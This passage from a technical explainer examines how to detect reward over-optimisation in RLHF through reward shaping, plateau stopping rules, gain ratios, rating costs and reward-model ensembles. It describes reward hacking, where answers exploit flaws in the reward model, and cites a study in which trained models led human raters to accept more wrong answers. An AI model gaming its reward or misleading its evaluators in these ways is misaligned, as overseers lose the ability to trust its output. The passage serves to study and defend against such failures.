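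The team's explanation is that GRPO has no critic to stabilise. GRPO's normalisation may also undo some of the shaping. For each question, it subtracts the answers' average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes two answers, with leads of four and five points. PAR gives them nearly equal rewards of 0.982 and 0.993, but GRPO turns these into −1 and +1, just as it would the raw scores. With more than two answers, the shaping can still change the relative spacing of the rewards, but dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall shrinkage.

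*Pref-GRPO* (2025), a study of image generators, describes the same amplification of tiny differences. Its method replaces each image's score with its win rate against other images made from the same prompt. This made training more stable, even when the researchers calculated the win rates from the original scores.

*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) independently tested PAR under GRPO and found modest gains. It used PAR as a comparison for its own method, which reduces the influence of answers that pull training in unusual directions. An AI judge rated the dialogue answers from 0 to 1.

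| Model and task | GRPO with the raw reward | GRPO with PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, dialogue | 0.835 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3-4B, dialogue | 0.867 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 54.8% | 55.0% |

The mathematics results give a rough idea of how much training runs vary by chance. The reward in those experiments has only two values, one for right answers and one for wrong, and standard GRPO turns any two values into the same pair of numbers, so applying a sigmoid first has no effect. The differences of 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points are therefore probably noise. The dialogue gains are somewhat larger in relative terms, but two models are not enough to be confident in them.

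### A plateau as a stopping signal

Fu and colleagues propose that developers stop training when the reward levels off. In their experiments with PAR, the win rate was still high around the start of the plateau, so stopping there would have given a good model without repeated tests of quality. Of the three methods, this comes closest to using diminishing returns as a warning sign.

The rule is better justified for PAR than for a raw score, because PAR has a maximum of 1. A raw score has no fixed maximum, so a plateau doesn't show how much room for improvement remains. If every answer leads by three points, the average PAR reward is 0.95, and doubling the lead would add less than 0.05. The reward model already predicts a win on almost every question, so further training has little to gain, even by that model's measure. The remaining rewards can then easily favour differences that the reward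 model scores inaccurately.

However, a high plateau shows only that the reward model predicts wins, which it can do wrongly. If a useless answer gains a six-point lead by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, its shaped reward is 0.998. Once the model being trained gives such answers to every question, the reward levels off just below 1, as it would if all the answers were excellent. The reward model in the Gemma2-2B experiment picked the better of two test answers only about 70% of the time, so its near-certain predictions need checking.

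A plateau well below 1 is also ambiguous. An average of 0.75 could mean that every answer has a modest lead, or that three-quarters of the answers are far ahead and the rest are far behind. The sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, so small improvements to the worst answers would barely raise the reward. The log-sigmoid doesn't have this problem, because it is steepest for poor answers.

When *SHIFT* (2026), a project on video generators, passed its reward through a sigmoid, the values bunched up near 0 or 1, the differences between videos almost disappeared and training stalled. The researchers went back to raw scores and limited how much any one video could influence an update. A plateau can therefore mean that the model has stopped receiving useful feedback, even though its output could still improve.

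Fu and colleagues give no figures for how often their rule would stop a run too early or too late. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports such error rates for a different plateau rule in simulated training runs. That rule stopped a run when its training loss had improved by less than 2% over three checkpoints. It caught 38% of the over-optimised runs and wrongly stopped 25% of the healthy ones. The rule uses training loss instead of a shaped reward, and the researchers designed the simulation so that loss levelled off in both kinds of run. The figures therefore illustrate how a plateau rule can fail, but they don't estimate how often Fu and colleagues' rule for PAR would.

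Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR also did little to raise the best win rate reached during training. Its main advantage is that quality stays high for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. They tested PAR only on dialogue and do not settle how quickly the reward should rise and level off.

In a small human check, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers from a PAR run with Gemma2-2B on HH-RLHF. They agreed with each other on 78% of the pairs and preferred the trained model's answers 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the AI judge's 68.5%. This supports the judge's overall win rate. But the pairs came from checkpoints throughout the run, and the team didn't report separate human results for the plateau, so the check doesn't show whether people would have chosen the same stopping point.

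## Measuring gains in rated quality directly

A developer who collects ratings during training can measure quality directly instead of inferring it from the score. The third claim is that the gain ratio, the gain in rated quality divided by the gain in score, falls before quality does.

### Why the ratio falls first

A smooth quality curve must flatten before it falls, so if the score keeps rising, the gain ratio shrinks to zero before quality declines. The third claim is therefore correct for smooth curves. When quality starts falling at a sharp corner, as in the min(x, y) example, there is no such warning.

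A falling ratio of quality gain to reward-model score gain doesn't prove that quality will decline. If quality grows with the square root of training, four equal stretches of training add 1, 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27, and the gains keep shrinking but never turn negative. If the score rises steadily over those stretches, the ratio falls by almost three-quarters, even though more training would still improve quality.

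No single value of the ratio marks the danger point either. *SeekJudge* (2026) gives figures for calculating the ratio for AI agents that learned to operate desktop software. Each run used one of three AI judges as the reward, while fixed rules checked whether the agent had really completed the task. The table shows average changes over 75 training steps, in percentage points.

| Judge used as the reward | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise in the rule-based pass rate | Gain ratio |
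|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 0.69 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 0.63 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 0.17 |

CUAJudge's pass rate rose more than twice as much as SeekJudge's, but the real improvement was about half as large. Most of CUAJudge's apparent gain was false, but the agents still got better, so even a ratio of 0.17 didn't mean that performance was falling.

### Estimating the ratio from one model

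Calculating the ratio doesn't always require ratings from two stages of training. Suppose a developer shifts a model slightly towards its own higher-scoring answers, in the way that ideal training does on the frontier. The average of any quantity then changes in proportion to its covariance with the score, which measures how strongly the two rise and fall together. For the score itself, that covariance is the variance, so the ratio for a small step is

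$$\frac{\text{gain in quality}}{\text{gain in score}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q, s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

This is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of quality against score for the model's current answers to a question.

In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, the slope is 0.94 for the starting model, 0.14 after one nat and −0.61 after two. If the rare answers are excellent instead of bad, the slope is 1 throughout. The score and KL divergence couldn't distinguish these cases, but a few hundred ratings at one nat could, because the rare answers make up 8% of the output by then. Reinforcement learning usually leaves the frontier, so in a real run the slope predicts only the effect of selecting a little harder among the answers the model already gives.

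In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to soft best-of-n, which favours high-scoring draws without always keeping the top one. Average quality peaks where the covariance between quality and the score's percentile reaches zero. For ordinary best-of-n, their method chooses the number of draws in advance, using a sample of answers whose quality is known. They tested it with a gold model and 12,600 answers to each of 800 questions, far more than people could rate.

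Their theorem that average quality changes direction at most once as the number of draws increases is too general as stated. Suppose an answer is good if its score lies between the 40th and 70th percentiles or in the top 1%. The highest-scoring of two draws is then good 35% of the time, compared with 12% for ten draws and 63% for 100. So even if measured quality falls, it may rise again with more draws.

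### What the ratings cost

Suppose that for each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), people make 1,000 comparisons between its answers and a fixed set of reference answers. For a win rate $w$ based on $n$ comparisons, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is $\sqrt{w(1-w)/n}$. The table uses win rates near 50% at three successive checkpoints.

| Quantity | Calculation | Standard error |
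|---|---|---|
| Win rate, $w_1$ | $\sqrt{0.25/1000}$ | 1.6 points |
| Gain, $w_2 - w_1$ | $\sqrt{2} \times 1.58$ | 2.2 points |
| Change in gain, $w_3 - 2w_2 + w_1$ | $\sqrt{6} \times 1.58$ | 3.9 points |

The last factor is √6 because the middle win rate counts twice, which quadruples its contribution to the variance, so the three contributions sum to 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. Detecting that gains have shrunk by a given amount therefore takes three times as many ratings per checkpoint as detecting a gain of that size, and it requires three checkpoints instead of two.

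If the win rate rises by ten points and then by four, the slowdown of six points is only about 1.5 standard errors, so chance could easily produce it. Detecting it with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 3,300 comparisons per checkpoint. According to Lambert, one human comparison costs about $1, and sometimes more than $10, so testing for one slowdown in one run would cost at least $10,000.

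Testing each checkpoint directly against the previous one, as CharacterFlywheel did with successive versions of its model, takes fewer human comparisons. Each win rate then measures a gain by itself, and the change between two gains has a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 3.9. A total of about 2,200 comparisons would be enough to detect the same slowdown, if people's preferences are consistent enough for successive gains to add up.

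Waiting for quality to fall can require more comparisons, because quality changes little near its peak. Detecting a one-point fall just as reliably would take almost 20,000 direct comparisons. The score in the denominator of the gain ratio adds little error, since a reward model can score thousands of answers with little compute. But the ratio becomes unreliable if the score has barely changed.

### What flattening tells a developer

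Even a precisely measured slowdown in quality gains is weak evidence of over-optimisation if sound runs slow down nearly as often. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fifth of runs are over-optimised, and that gains flatten in 90% of those runs and 80% of sound ones. Out of 100 runs, gains would flatten in 18 over-optimised runs and 64 sound ones. A flattening would therefore raise the probability of over-optimisation from 20% to only 22% (18 out of 82).

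Seeing no flattening is more informative, because it lowers the probability of over-optimisation to 11%. If only 10% of sound runs flattened, seeing flattening would raise that probability to 69%.

Nobody seems to have measured how often gains in rated quality diminish in sound runs or in over-optimised ones. The rate among sound runs could realistically be high, though, because the best attainable quality levels off as KL divergence increases, even with a perfect reward model.

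### Other reward models in place of people

A held-out reward model, which scores the answers but is not used in training, is a cheaper substitute for human ratings. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised against only one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's scores no longer carried over to the other's.

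Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, argued that such a test can understate the problem if both reward models start from the same pretrained model. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one reward model chose the best of several answers, others from the same pretrained copy overrated its choices compared with reward models from the other copies.

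Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, optimised against five reward models, using either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods prevented over-optimisation in best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, and in PPO when combined with a small KL penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models helped but didn't solve the problem, because all their models rewarded some of the same faults, such as formulaic answers. Their results probably differ from Coste and colleagues' partly because they used human preferences, while Coste and colleagues used a gold model's labels, sometimes with random mistakes added. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved that optimising an average of more and more reward models removes the effect of the models' independent errors but not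 the effect of their shared bias.

Disagreement among reward models might also serve as a warning. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the models' rankings agreed less as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what this signal misses. They treat each of J scores as the true quality plus a shared error c and a separate error u. Then

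$$\text{error variance of the average} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

For the same error variance per model, models that share more of their error agree more closely, but their average is less reliable. For example, suppose five models each have an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, their average has an error variance of 0.20 and their disagreement is 0.80. If 90% of the variance is shared, the average has an error variance of 0.92 and disagreement is 0.08.

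Further analysis of the scores can't reveal the error that the models share. If five models all score an answer 8, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all five overrate it by 3. Afrin and Shihab conclude that a developer needs an outside measure of quality or a justified assumption about the errors. A developer with only one outside measure can't distinguish its noise from shared error, so Afrin and Shihab recommend two different kinds, such as an exact check and a held-out judge.

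Recent measurements suggest that AI judges share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families provide about as much information as two independent ones, and that going beyond five judges adds almost nothing. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. These judges labelled fixed items, so the figures don't include the further harm optimisation can do by favouring answers that exploit a shared error.

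*Rubric Dropout* scores outputs every 20 training steps with a stronger, held-out judge from another model family, and checks whether the gap between its scores and the training judge's is widening. A constant bias in either judge can't widen the gap. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that the size of the gap depends on the units of the score, and that independent noise can widen it while quality is still rising. The held-out judge's scores are a better guide on their own. A fall in them is good evidence of over-optimisation, but a continued rise is weaker evidence of progress, because an error shared with the training judge would raise both judges' scores.

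AI judges cost less than a cent per comparison, so they could supply the 9,900 comparisons for the slowdown test for under $100. However, Lambert describes AI preference data as biased but not very noisy, and human data as the reverse. More comparisons would reduce the noise in either kind of data, but not the bias.

### When the raters are mistaken

Human ratings can also rise without any real improvement. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how often people approved of a model's answers with whether the answers were correct, before and after training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

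The team hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which model had written each one, and earned more for correct judgements. The table also shows how often they accepted wrong answers to questions that both models got wrong.

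| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With 250 questions, a gain in approval has a standard error of up to about 4.5 points, so the six-point rise could be chance. The increases in accepted wrong answers are much larger. After training, some incorrect programs passed every test the students wrote, while earlier ones typically failed the first test.

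In these results, the gain ratio would be positive because approval rose along with the training reward. A developer who relied on it would see progress even though correctness had barely changed.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training set-up. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and it also cut off about a third of the programming problems. The reward model was never given the passages, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it.

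They repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they again withheld the passage from the reward model and cut it short for the language model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only this setting and didn't repeat the human study.

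Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique, that many developers shorten their training inputs and that withholding the passage imitates human raters who have no time to check long sources. But a model that can't see the passage has little to learn except persuasion, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. It is better evidence about the experiment's raters, who had the passage and still accepted more wrong answers after the model's training.

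Developers can check for false gains in rated quality by mixing questions with known answers into the rating work and tracking how often raters approve wrong answers. If that rate rises during training, part of the gain is false. Many chat questions have no answer key, so developers would have to give some raters more time or ask experts to check a sample.
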